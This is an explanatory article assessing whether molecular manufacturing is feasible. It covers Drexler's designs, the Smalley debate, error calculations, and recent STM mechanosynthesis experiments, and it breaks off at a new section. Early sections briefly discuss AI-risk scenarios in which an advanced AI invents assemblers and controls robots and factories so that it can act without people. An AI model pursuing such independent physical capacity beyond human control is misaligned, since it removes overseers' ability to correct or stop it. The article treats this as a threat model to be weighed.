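# Molecular Manufacturing, Robot Bodies and Rapid Replication: Feasibility and the Role of AI

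## What molecular manufacturing is, and how robots and AI come into it

Molecular manufacturing is a hypothetical way of making things in which machines the size of large molecules would control where each chemical bond in a product forms, by holding reactive molecules and bringing them together at planned positions. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea between the late 1970s and 1992. He argued that factories working this way could make almost anything that is chemically stable, including more factories, quickly and from common raw materials. Nobody has built such a factory, or any of the general-purpose machines that would go into one.

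In some accounts of how AI could become dangerous, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's, an advanced AI invents molecular manufacturing and uses it to build machines of its own. Whether that is plausible depends at least as much on chemistry and factory engineering as on AI.

### Atoms, bonds and heat

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, gives the width of an atom as about a third of a nanometre and that of a bacterium as about a thousand nanometres in its glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*. About three thousand atoms would fit in a row across one bacterium. The robot arm Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* (1986) was a hundred atoms long, or roughly 30 nanometres.

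Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons, would hold such an arm together. These bonds are strong, have a preferred length and direction, and usually last until something supplies the energy to break them. In diamond, every carbon atom has four covalent bonds to its neighbours, which is why diamond is so stiff.

At the molecular scale, heat is the motion of atoms and molecules, which vibrate in a solid and tumble and collide in a liquid. A chemist who mixes two reagents relies on those collisions and has little control over where on a molecule the reaction happens. Drexler gives the example of a rounded molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, one of which a chemist wants to replace. Stirring in another reagent will seldom work, because a small molecule seldom reacts at just one particular site on a large one. Chemists avoid this problem when they build chains such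 as DNA by adding one unit at a time to the only open end. A solid object has many open sites at once, so a machine that could hold the incoming molecule against the chosen site would have an advantage.

Thermal motion also makes the machine's arm vibrate, and if its tip strays as far as a neighbouring site, the bond forms in the wrong place. Drexler responded by citing living cells, some of which copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations at ordinary temperatures. These cells use enzymes to proofread and correct the copy, and he allowed that his own machines might well need something similar. The example shows that warm molecular machinery can be accurate. It is weaker evidence that a rigid arm could build diamond accurately, because the DNA enzymes carry out a narrow set of reactions, in water, and can correct their mistakes.

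### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974. Drexler used it in 1986 for what he also called molecular technology, meaning the handling of individual atoms and molecules with control and precision. He contrasted this with "bulk technology", which ranges from chipped flint to silicon chips, because even chip makers add and remove atoms in huge numbers at once.

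Most people who work in nanotechnology today use the word for making particles, films, coatings and devices whose useful properties come from structure a few nanometres across. They make nearly all of these in bulk, by mixing, heating, depositing and etching. This is an established science with products on sale. But better coatings are not evidence that Drexler's machines would work, and the size of the nanomaterials industry doesn't show how close they are. Politicians have helped to blur the difference. When Bill Clinton presented the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, he cited the physicist Richard Feynman's question about what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. Writers who want to avoid the confusion call Drexler's programme molecular nanotechnology and its method of production molecular manufacturing, or atomically precise manufacturing.

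### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

Feynman gave his talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", at a meeting of the American Physical Society in California on 29 December 1959. According to the extracts in NIMS's *Richard Feynman's Talk at Caltech in 1959*, his subject was how to manipulate and control things on a small scale, a field where he thought "an enormous amount can be done in principle". He pictured miniature factories in which small machines would build smaller ones. As a physicist, he judged that machines could be made much smaller than those of his day. Drexler came across the talk only in 1979, after he had begun developing his own ideas, though popular histories often start the field with it.

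Drexler proposed a route to molecular manufacturing in a short 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery, which could then position reactive groups of atoms precisely. Proteins were a sensible place to start because cells already use them as motors, struts and catalysts.

*Engines of Creation* presented a far more ambitious version of the argument to the general public five years later. In the book, a first generation of protein machines builds a second generation from tougher materials. These later machines could work in a vacuum or at temperatures that would destroy a protein. Drexler concluded that his machines "definitely are feasible" because existing molecular machines perform a range of basic functions, and engineers can combine parts that perform such functions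 into complex machines. He expected them to transform the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

The two facts don't fully support the conclusion. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in cells, follows a program, but it only joins amino acids into chains. Drexler himself pointed out that no cell makes diamond fibre. His explanation was that evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot shut down its protein machinery to install something better. This is a good reason not to treat the absence of such machines in nature as proof that they are impossible, but it isn't evidence that they would work.

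*Nanosystems* (1992), a revision of Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, was his attempt to supply the missing engineering. It devotes whole chapters to questions that his popular book had covered in a paragraph: how far heat makes a part stray, how often a molecule lands in the wrong place, and how much energy moving parts waste. Further chapters work through bearings, gears, a mechanical computer and a model manufacturing system, and the last part sets out stages by which chemists might get from today's proteins to machines of diamond-like material. An appendix defends his method, which he calls "theoretical applied science" and which involves analysing devices that nobody can yet make, leaving wide margins where knowledge is poor. The book offers calculations in place of analogies, but no experiments on the machines themselves, which would have needed tools that did not exist.

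It also marked a change in what proponents wanted to build. The assemblers proposed in 1986 were free-floating devices that could multiply in a vat of chemicals. Technical proposals since 1992 have mostly replaced these with machinery fixed in place inside a factory, and in 2007 Drexler wrote that self-replicating assemblers were needlessly complex and inefficient. Copying remained part of the programme, since *Nanosystems* discusses making further manufacturing systems as part of its model system.

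### Assemblers, nanofactories, replicators and diamondoid

Mechanosynthesis is chemical synthesis in which mechanical positioning determines where bonds form or break. An assembler is a proposed device that builds structures this way. Drexler's 1986 version contained about a million atoms and looked like a box with a stubby arm. Conveyors brought molecules to the arm, a tape of instructions directed its motions, and exchangeable tips did the chemistry. A ribosome fits a loose definition of an assembler, but *Nanosystems* defines molecular manufacturing as the work of "nonbiological molecular machinery", as quoted in a review on the technology news site Slashdot.

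In the main text of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler claims that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, quotes his note that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". It also traces the phrase "universal assembler" to a section heading in his book. People often credit Drexler with the idea of a universal assembler that could make anything, and the claim in his main text is broad enough to explain the misunderstanding.

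A nanofactory is a proposed fixed factory in which vast numbers of molecular machines would work together to make small parts and join them into larger ones, up to a product of ordinary size. Its proponents do not think it is close. *Nanofactory*, a page that sets out their case, lists four technical capabilities that must be developed first, including diamond mechanosynthesis.

A replicator is a system of any size that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. A bacterium is a replicator, a nanofactory that could build another nanofactory would be one, and so would a network of mines, power stations and robot factories that could reproduce every part of itself without human labour.

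Most of these designs would be built from diamondoid, a stiff covalent solid that resembles diamond but need not be pure carbon. Chemists generally use the word for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, which they can buy. The two senses are easy to confuse in a literature search.

### The chain of claims

The argument that molecular manufacturing could soon fill the world with machines consists of five claims, each depending at least partly on the ones before it.

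1. Placement: a machine can put molecules where a design requires and bond them there, over and over, with very few errors.
2. The factory: engineers can combine enormous numbers of these operations into a working plant, with its own supply of parts, power, cooling and error control.
3. Copying: the plant can build another like itself, and do so quickly.
4. Robots: such plants can turn out large and complicated machines, robot bodies included.
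5. AI: artificial intelligence could bring all this about soon.

Atom placement could work even if fast copying did not, as Drexler's best-known calculation shows. He supposed a replicator of one billion atoms whose arm places a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes, and if every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, as long as the raw materials lasted. The arithmetic is right, but the speed is an assumption, which he supported by noting that the fastest enzymes process almost a million molecules per second and that small limbs can move faster than large ones. If the arm placed only one atom per second, the chemistry would still work, but the machine would need about 32 years to copy itself.

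A factory might also work but be unable to reproduce without supplies from outside. Drexler compared this to rabbits, which multiply but have to get their vitamins from food. A factory that depended on computer chips from elsewhere could grow only as fast as the chips arrived.

The claim about robots depends least on the others, because ordinary industry already makes robots. Drexler described a plant run by the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc that produced 250 machines a month, 100 of them robots, with nineteen workers in its machining section by day and none at night. He thought such automation would eventually lead to a "clanking replicator", an industry of conventional machines that reproduces itself, but he was sure that assemblers would come first. If the chemistry never works, conventional machines could still produce large numbers of robots, though more slowly and clumsily.

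Critics and experimenters have therefore worked on different parts of the argument. The chemist Richard Smalley, who debated Drexler in print in 2003, disputed the claim about placement, and the laboratory experiments of 2025 and 2026 also bear mostly on that claim. The whole argument requires all five claims to be true, so their probabilities have to be multiplied. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each claim were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

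### Why AI comes in twice

Software needs people or robots to act on the physical world and to power, repair and replace the hardware it runs on. An AI system that controlled robots, and factories to make more of them, could do all this without people, which is why physical machinery matters to arguments about AI risk.

AI first enters these arguments as a possible inventor, a role Drexler described in 1986 as automated engineering. His main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that designed fleets for a naval war game and, with Lenat's help, won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited the program with about 40 per cent of the results. Drexler expected its successors to design molecular machines and test them in simulation years before anyone could build them, so that finished designs would be ready when the first assemblers arrived.

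AI's other role is to control robot bodies, which are of little use without a capable controller. Drexler warned that molecular nanotechnology and advanced AI together would produce robots good enough for a state to discard its workers. The two roles require different abilities, and an AI system may have either without the other. For example, a system that designs excellent catalysts may be hopeless at getting a robot to carry a box upstairs.

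In recent threat scenarios, AI arrives first and invents the assemblers. In Drexler's book, the order is reversed: assemblers build the very fast AI, a machine that does a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds. Drexler considered assemblers the safer forecast because he thought genuine AI would require new science. He also expected experiments to delay an AI engineer only a little, because assemblers would make its apparatus within minutes. That argument doesn't apply to the recent scenarios, since an AI that does not yet have assemblers must wait for ordinary laboratories.

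## Whether molecules can be built by mechanical placement

To build molecules by mechanical placement, a machine would have to repeat one small operation an enormous number of times. In each operation, a tool carries a reactive molecular fragment to a chosen site, bonds it there and releases it. This can fail if heat moves the tool off target, the fragment reacts in an unintended way, or the tool doesn't release the fragment. A short formula describes most of the effect of heat. Drexler and his critics have disagreed mainly about the chemistry.

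### One step of mechanosynthesis

The example that proponents have studied most closely uses a carbon dimer, a pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. In *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2003), Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two leading advocates of molecular manufacturing, proposed a tool that would add dimers to a growing diamond. Its tip is a small cage of carbon and hydrogen with two atoms of another element, such as silicon or germanium, at the top. The dimer sits across these two atoms like a plank across two posts.

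1. In a vacuum, a positioning device moves the loaded tool above a chosen spot on the diamond, where the surface carbon atoms have bonds to spare.
2. The device lowers the tool until the dimer bonds to the surface. The dimer now has bonds to the tool and to the diamond at the same time.
3. The device pulls the tool back, and one set of bonds has to break. If the bonds to the tool are the weaker ones, the dimer should stay on the diamond.
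4. The empty tool goes off to collect another dimer.

Merkle and Freitas therefore wanted a tool that held the dimer fairly weakly but kept it in a strained shape, so that it would bond readily to the surface. This is difficult because the tool can grip the dimer only by bonding to it. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a review by a pseudonymous computational physicist, compares the job to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing the hand away.

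A machine can break bonds by twisting as well as pulling. For his 2003 debate with Smalley, Drexler supplied a picture of a tool that inserts a carbon fragment into a strained double bond, twists 90 degrees to break half of its own double bond to the fragment, and then pulls to break the rest. A chemist working with a flask of molecules cannot twist a chosen one, so mechanosynthesis might allow some reactions that ordinary chemistry does not.

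### How far heat moves the tip

A tool on the end of an arm behaves roughly like a weight on a spring, and heat keeps it jiggling. The average energy that heat stores in such a spring, along any one direction, is ½k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Pushing the spring a distance x out of place stores ½k_sx², where k_s is its stiffness. Setting the two equal gives the typical position error:

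σ = √(k_BT/k_s)

At 300 K, about room temperature, k_BT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The tool's positional error is then about 0.02 nanometres if its support has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, and about 0.2 nanometres if the stiffness is 0.1 newtons per metre. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the error is about an eighth of a bond length with the stiffer support and more than a whole bond length with the softer one.

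| Stiffness (N/m) | Error at 300 K (nm) | Error at 80 K (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0033 |

Drexler wants to build with diamondoid mainly because it is stiff. He calculated in *Nanosystems* that thermal motion at room temperature would displace a diamondoid arm about 100 nanometres tall and 30 nanometres thick by only a modest fraction of an atom's width. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that every part between the tool tip and the workpiece has to be stiff, not just the arm. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre on a mounting of 0.1 newtons per metre has a combined stiffness slightly below that of the mounting alone.

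Because of the square root, halving the error requires four times the stiffness. Cooling the machine from room temperature to 80 K, close to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, also roughly halves the error. The formula treats the whole support as one classical spring, but very light, stiff parts also have some quantum motion that cooling cannot remove, which Drexler treated separately in *Nanosystems*.

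How small the error must be depends on the reaction. *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), a later simulation of the dimer tool, puts the largest tolerable misplacement of a lone dimer at 0.05 nanometres in one direction and 0.1 in the other. For a dimer that has to fit between two others, the tighter limit is 0.03 nanometres. With a support stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, and assuming the usual bell-curve spread of positions, the tip would be more than 0.05 nanometres off about 1.4 per cent of the time and more than 0.03 nanometres off about 14 per cent of the time. Reducing that 14 per cent to one in a million would require a stiffness of about 110 newtons per metre, or about 30 at 80 K. Heat therefore does not rule out placement, but a factory using this reaction would need a much stiffer support than the textbook example of 10 newtons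 per metre.

Chemists raised the problem of vibration early on. *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), a debate with Drexler in the *Whole Earth Review*, quoted Robert Silby, a chemistry professor at MIT, who complained that Drexler treated molecules as mechanical parts when they in fact vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that all machines vibrate and bend but still work, that heat becomes a crucial design issue at this scale, and that he had calculated its effects. He was right on this point, because vibration rules out only floppy arms for fine work.

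### Wrong reactions and missed reactions

A fragment in exactly the right place can still react in the wrong way. Suppose that it can bond as the designer intended or in some other way that needs more energy, and call the difference ΔE. If the atoms have time to settle into thermal equilibrium, the chance of the wrong result relative to the right one is roughly

exp(−ΔE/k_BT)

Chemists usually give such energies in electronvolts (eV), and at room temperature k_BT is about 0.026 eV. A gap of 0.1 eV allows one wrong result for about every 48 right ones, a gap of 0.36 eV about one in a million, and a gap of 0.5 eV about one in 250 million. If a designer can find reactions with gaps of at least 0.5 eV, heat will therefore cause very few errors.

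The estimated failure rate depends on the energy gap used to calculate it. Merkle and Freitas expected their calculated energies to be off by up to 0.14 eV on average, and an error of that size changes the predicted failure rate by a factor of more than 200. They thought this would matter little because a machine that controls where molecules meet has already excluded most alternative reactions. That is reasonable for reactions elsewhere on the molecule, but it doesn't apply to alternatives at the chosen site, such as the dimer coming away again with the tool.

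The formula can also fail outright. When a reaction is too fast or too one-sided to reverse, the result depends on the energy barriers along the way, and the energies of the end products may predict it poorly. A new bond can release several electronvolts, more than a hundred times k_BT, which briefly leaves the nearby atoms far from equilibrium. The tool also changes the energies as it pulls. Finally, nobody can calculate the probability of a wrong reaction they have not thought of.

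A reaction may also fail to happen in time. With the rate formula that Merkle and Freitas used, two molecules held together at room temperature would cross a barrier of 0.4 eV about a million times a second, but a barrier of 0.6 eV only about 500 times a second. In 2003 Drexler claimed that "suitably chosen" reactants would allow a million or more steps a second, with the reliability of digital switches in a computer. On these figures, the reactants would need a low barrier to the wanted reaction and high barriers to all others. A machine can lower a barrier by pushing on the molecules, but the push may also lower the barrier to an unwanted reaction.

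Rick Danheiser, another chemist cited by Garfinkel and also at MIT, said that Drexler's design for a mechanical computer contained ring-shaped structures that could not exist. One ring resembled cyclobutadiene, a square of four carbon atoms that starts reacting with itself when warmed to 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that this reaction requires two of the molecules to meet, which would never happen in his machine. According to Drexler, Danheiser agreed with him on the telephone. Garfinkel then wrote as if the rings fell apart by themselves at that temperature, and Drexler corrected him.

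Drexler had the stronger argument in this exchange, and it applies to more than the one ring. Much of what chemists call instability is a tendency to react with neighbouring molecules, so a machine that controls which molecules are nearby can use parts that would react almost immediately in a flask. Its interior must be kept free of stray molecules. Garfinkel asked how Drexler would keep them out, and how parts would get onto the conveyor belts in the right position. Drexler answered that the machine would have solid walls, with selective binding sites at the intake to pick the wanted molecules out of a solution. This describes what such a machine would have to do but leaves most of the design work undone.

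### Fat fingers

Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his own work in nanotechnology. But by 2001 he had decided that the assembler, the book's central device, was impossible, and he explained why in *Scientific American*. He included an estimate of how fast assemblers could produce goods, but he based his case for impossibility on two objections about chemistry.

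Richard Smalley called one of his objections the problem of fat fingers. He wrote that in an ordinary reaction, between five and fifteen atoms near the site move together in a complicated way. He argued that an assembler would need a manipulator for each atom to control the reaction, and that the manipulators are themselves made of atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, in which Freitas and Merkle answer him point by point, quotes his conclusion that "there just isn't enough room in the nanometer-size reaction region".

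Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, as Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done with an STM. This is a good reply, although they were counting molecules rather than atoms, as Smalley had. Drexler dealt with the atoms more directly in an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, with an introduction by Baum (*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003). Drexler wrote that the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours as it moves, so they don't need separate fingers to hold them.

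He also accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, saying that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, never individual atoms. His 1981 paper supports this, but he had helped create the confusion. He admitted in his replies to Garfinkel that he had sometimes used language that suggested building literally atom by atom.

The fat-fingers objection rules out any machine that would grip each atom separately, as Smalley and Drexler agreed. It does not apply to a tool that holds a fragment by one end, because bonds hold the fragment's other atoms in place.

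Smalley made a better version of the argument in his last letter. A robot arm can control a molecule's position and angle, which take at most six numbers to describe. A reaction follows a path through a space with many more dimensions, because every atom involved can move. In a much-quoted comparison, he likened this to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He said the arm would usually produce a reaction other than the one you wanted.

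This is a serious objection, but it doesn't prove that mechanical placement is impossible. The arm doesn't need to steer every atom if the atoms would fall into the right arrangement by themselves once the molecules meet in the right position. Whether they would depends on energy barriers and gaps, and will vary from one reaction to the next.

### Sticky fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley's other objection in 2001 was that the manipulator's atoms would stick to whatever it was carrying, so it often could not release it in the right place. Garfinkel had made much the same point in 1990, writing that a lone atom would cling to almost anything and that removing it might take more energy than the machine had. Proteins that handle molecular fragments generally manage only one or two kinds each, and the wrong protein either fails to hold the fragment or binds to it permanently. Drexler had answered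 that assemblers would use many specialised tools with a standard handle, but Garfinkel thought this only restated the question.

Smalley had claimed that sticking was a fundamental obstacle. Drexler and his allies replied that enzymes and ribosomes pick up molecules and let them go again. These examples refute the claim that the obstacle is fundamental, but they don't show that a dry, rigid tool could let go of a piece of diamond.

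Smalley focused his next letter on this gap. He agreed that an assembler using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, but asked where it would get them, and how it would detect damaged ones and correct mistakes. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler meant some enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wanted to hear about it, since it had "eluded us for centuries".

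Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as a solvent and random motion do in a flask. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could stand in for the solvent's influence on the reaction. A held molecule would also strike its target at the best angle more than a trillion times a second, which would speed the reaction as a catalyst does. On the range of products, he pointed out that chemists already make materials such as metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes in solution and by chemical vapour deposition, in which a solid grows from a gas.

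Smalley still insisted that the arm would need an enzyme-like tool at its end and that any such tool would need a liquid. Drexler's example of diamond, which already grows from gas with no liquid present, counts against this as a general rule. The objection does rule out an arm working in a vacuum with a natural enzyme on its end, but Drexler wasn't proposing that design.

### A very short list?

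The part of Smalley's case that still stands is his doubt about how many reactions would work reliably. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list".

With a short list, mechanosynthesis would still be possible, but as a specialised technique for a few materials rather than the basis for factories that make almost anything chemically stable. A short list would also make it harder for such a factory to copy itself, since the list would have to cover every part of the factory.

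Proponents have tried to show that a fairly small set of tools would be enough. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008) proposes nine tools and calculates the reactions they would perform. The three main ones remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom and place a carbon dimer. The other six are auxiliary tools and handles. This is a serious answer to Smalley because it names specific reactions that others can check. It also narrows the claim considerably, to diamond-type structures built in an extremely good vacuum, and all the results are calculated rather than experimental.

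The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. Freitas and Merkle argued that a single workable design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every conceivable design. Garfinkel had noticed the same asymmetry in 1990 and was exasperated that Drexler could respond to the failure of any one structure by drawing another. Both are right about the logic, but the difficulty of proving something impossible is not a reason to think it likely, and a critic who finds fault with each design in turn still learns something about how hard the problem is.

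Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thinks that Drexler won his debate with Smalley, and that the mathematics in Drexler's *Nanosystems* holds up well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths the book suggests. He also found only a handful of relevant published experiments. His verdict seems right on Smalley's "fat fingers" objection, which held that a manipulator's fingers would be too bulky to place individual atoms. The two men's letters could not have settled how many reactions mechanical placement can carry out, because that has to be worked out one reaction at a time.

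### The germanium tool

The carbon dimer tool best shows what that work involves. Merkle and Freitas first studied the tool alone, with no diamond in the calculation. Pulling the dimer off would take 8.79 eV if the two supporting atoms were silicon, 7.80 eV if they were germanium and 6.15 eV if they were lead. Merkle and Freitas roughly estimated that even with lead, heat at room temperature would take about 10⁹⁰ seconds to shake the dimer loose. The tool would therefore not drop the dimer on the way, but it would not release it by itself either.

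A simple comparison of binding energies suggests that the dimer should stay on the diamond when the machine pulls the germanium tool away. The tool holds the dimer with 7.8 eV, and Sternberg, Kaukonen and colleagues, in *Growth of (110) diamond using pure dicarbon*, calculated independently that a dimer gains 8 to 10 eV by bonding to this kind of diamond surface.

In a follow-up study, which titotal describes in detail, Mann and colleagues modeled the tool and the surface together, with less encouraging results. They used density functional theory, a standard way of approximating the quantum mechanics of a group of atoms. When the loaded tool touches the diamond, the energy falls by about 3 eV, so the bonds form easily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the dimer behind then takes about 5 eV.

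The machine can supply the 5 eV by pulling, so the energy requirement is not a great problem. If none of it were recovered, it would come to about 20 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, or between 5 and 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The greater problem is that the dimer can come away with the tool, which undoes the placement, and in this calculation that outcome had the lower energy. When Mann and colleagues simulated the motion of the atoms, the germanium tool failed to leave the dimer behind in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool failed in every run.

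They explained the occasional success by noting that the right outcome needed only about 1 eV more than the wrong one, and that the simulated atoms had 17 eV of internal energy between them. titotal reasonably wanted a fuller explanation. Room temperature alone gives 220 atoms about 17 eV, and 1 eV of it very rarely gathers in the right bond at the right moment. For a gap of 1 eV, the equilibrium formula gives odds of less than one in 10¹⁶. One success in five is inconsistent with those odds, so either the gap was much smaller when the bonds broke or the tool's pull had an effect that the formula leaves out.

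A team that included Freitas and Merkle then ran a larger simulation, which took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, according to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*. *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* reports much better results for germanium. The germanium tool placed its dimer at both 80 K and room temperature. It also placed a second dimer one space along, and a third in the gap between them. The silicon tool was controllable only at 80 K. A tin version released the dimer, but the surface pulled on the tin atoms and distorted the tool.

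titotal found it odd that the atoms should end up in the higher-energy state every time, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to settle the matter. The doubt seems reasonable. The outcome depends on a difference of perhaps 1 or 2 eV between two bond energies of about 8 eV each, so an error of 10 or 20 per cent in either could reverse the answer. The number of runs matters too. Even a hundred successes in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. A factory would need a far lower rate than that, and simulations at 100,000 processor hours a study cannot establish one by counting.

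Even if each placement were more likely to succeed, the tools could still damage one another. Mann and colleagues found that if two loaded tools met dimer to dimer, they would tend to fuse and become useless. A loaded tool could also pull hydrogen atoms off the side of another, ruining the dimer it carried. A designer could keep the tools apart, but a factory would need vast numbers of them working close together.

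These problems don't rule out every possible tool. A designer could try other elements at the tip, or pass a fragment along a series of tips that each bind it more tightly than the one before. Drexler's replies largely showed that the fat fingers objection was a misunderstanding, but they did not do the same for sticking. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, moved football-shaped carbon molecules across silicon with a scanning probe at room temperature. In a 2004 critique of the dimer tool, which titotal quotes, he asked how one tool would find another to prepare it for use. He had also lost count of the experiments that ended when a molecule stuck to his probe and would not come off.

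## What laboratories have built atom by atom

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms one at a time across a nickel surface to spell out the company's name. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the tiny current that flows across the gap. The current drops roughly tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre the gap widens, so the tip can detect single atoms as it scans. When the tip is slightly closer, it can also move them.

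The famous pictures are weak evidence for mechanosynthesis. Xenon rarely forms chemical bonds, and only a weak attraction held the atoms to the nickel, which was kept close to absolute zero. A molecular factory would have to make and break covalent bonds, which are far stronger.

In the 1990s physicists learned to break some chemical bonds by using electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. Others then let a gas react at the bare spots to place single phosphorus atoms, and built transistors around them. The placement is not quite exact, because the gas molecules arrive in random orientations (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*). Other groups have joined molecules by pushing them together on a metal surface, which works mainly for flat products.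 In 2017 Taleana Huff, Robert Wolkow and colleagues came closer to what Drexler had in mind when they bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon by mechanical contact.

Diamond proved much harder. In 2008 Moriarty's group at Nottingham set out to test diamond mechanosynthesis in the laboratory, but it dropped the diamond work after about ten months because it could hardly image the surface. The group continued with silicon, and in 2012 it published a study of how the state of the probe alters images of silicon at 5 K, a problem that affects the whole field. Experimenters usually prepare a tip by touching it to a surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at the end. Such a tip may be good enough for imaging, but in mechanosynthesis the tip acts as a reagent, so getting the same reaction every time requires the same arrangement of atoms.

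A private company had been working on the problem for about fifteen years without publishing its results when titotal reviewed the subject in 2023. Research seemed to have nearly stopped, which was a reasonable conclusion from the published record.

### The company behind the new results

Damian Allis, a computational chemist, joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. According to his biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle, who proposed the germanium dimer tool in 2003, co-wrote the company's main papers.

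The Canadian government has paid for part of the work through its Strategic Innovation Fund. Brian Wang, who says he was one of the firm's first angel investors, puts the contribution at $40 million in his article *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*. He took the figure from an AI-written summary of public information, so it needs some caution.

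The company's first preprint on its tools, released in August 2025, described a molecule with a germanium atom at the centre and four short arms, each a carbon atom capped with iodine. Three arms attach to silicon and the fourth sticks up. Without its cap, the fourth arm is a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), Allis called this nearly the smallest possible feedstock for building with carbon. Three more preprints, released between December 2025 and June 2026, report reactions.

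### Turning the microscope around

All three rely on a technique that CBN calls inverted-mode STM. In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip scans a flat surface. CBN made the moving probe flat and put designed molecules on the surface underneath to serve as the sharp points. The current flows mostly where the gap is narrowest, so imaging works whichever side carries the sharp point. Each tall molecule produces an image of the flat probe passing over it.

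Barrera and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Chemists make the tool molecule in ordinary glassware. It has a rigid cage of carbon with one germanium atom in it, three legs that bind to silicon, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine.
2. They warm the powder in a vacuum so that a thin scattering of molecules lands on a clean silicon wafer. Some molecules stand upright on all three legs.
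3. The probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Five minutes at 1,200 °C cleans it and flattens its top into a crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. The experimenters will build on this terrace.
4. They cool everything to about 4 K with liquid helium and scan the probe over the wafer. An upright molecule gives a sharp image of the terrace, and they choose a spot on it.
5. They raise the voltage until the iodine comes off, which exposes a carbon atom with an unpaired electron. The image changes and the measured height jumps by about 0.2 nanometres, so they can tell that it has worked.
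6. They line up the bare carbon with the chosen spot, set the voltage to zero, bring the two sides together and pull them apart again. If nothing has changed, they try again 0.05 nanometres deeper.
7. They move the probe to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

This approach largely solves the problem of the unknown tip, because the tool is a molecule whose structure chemists have checked by standard methods, and many identical ones are nearby. The approach also allows several tools to work on the same spot in turn, which any assembly process needs. Experimenters still have to pick out the molecules that landed the right way up, which they do by image quality.

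Mechanical motion alone performs only the transfer itself, which happens at zero volts. Voltage removes the iodine, and in the carbon experiments it also prepared the sites on the silicon. This reliance on voltage matters less because ultraviolet light can also remove the iodine, and CBN has shown that a tool can prepare a site mechanically.

### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues reported that demonstration in the December 2025 preprint. They covered the probe's terrace with hydrogen, aimed a bare carbon at one hydrogen atom and tried to pull the hydrogen off. They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be between about 82 and 99 per cent.

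The reaction is easy by design. Hydrogen binds about 2 eV more strongly to this kind of carbon than to silicon. At a larger separation, the calculated energy barrier is 1.2 eV, which heat at 4 K would essentially never overcome, since k_BT is then only about 0.0003 eV. As the two sides approach each other, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the hydrogen moves across. The tool's position therefore determines where and when the reaction happens. This is mechanosynthesis in the strict sense, although it only removes material.

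### Placing carbon

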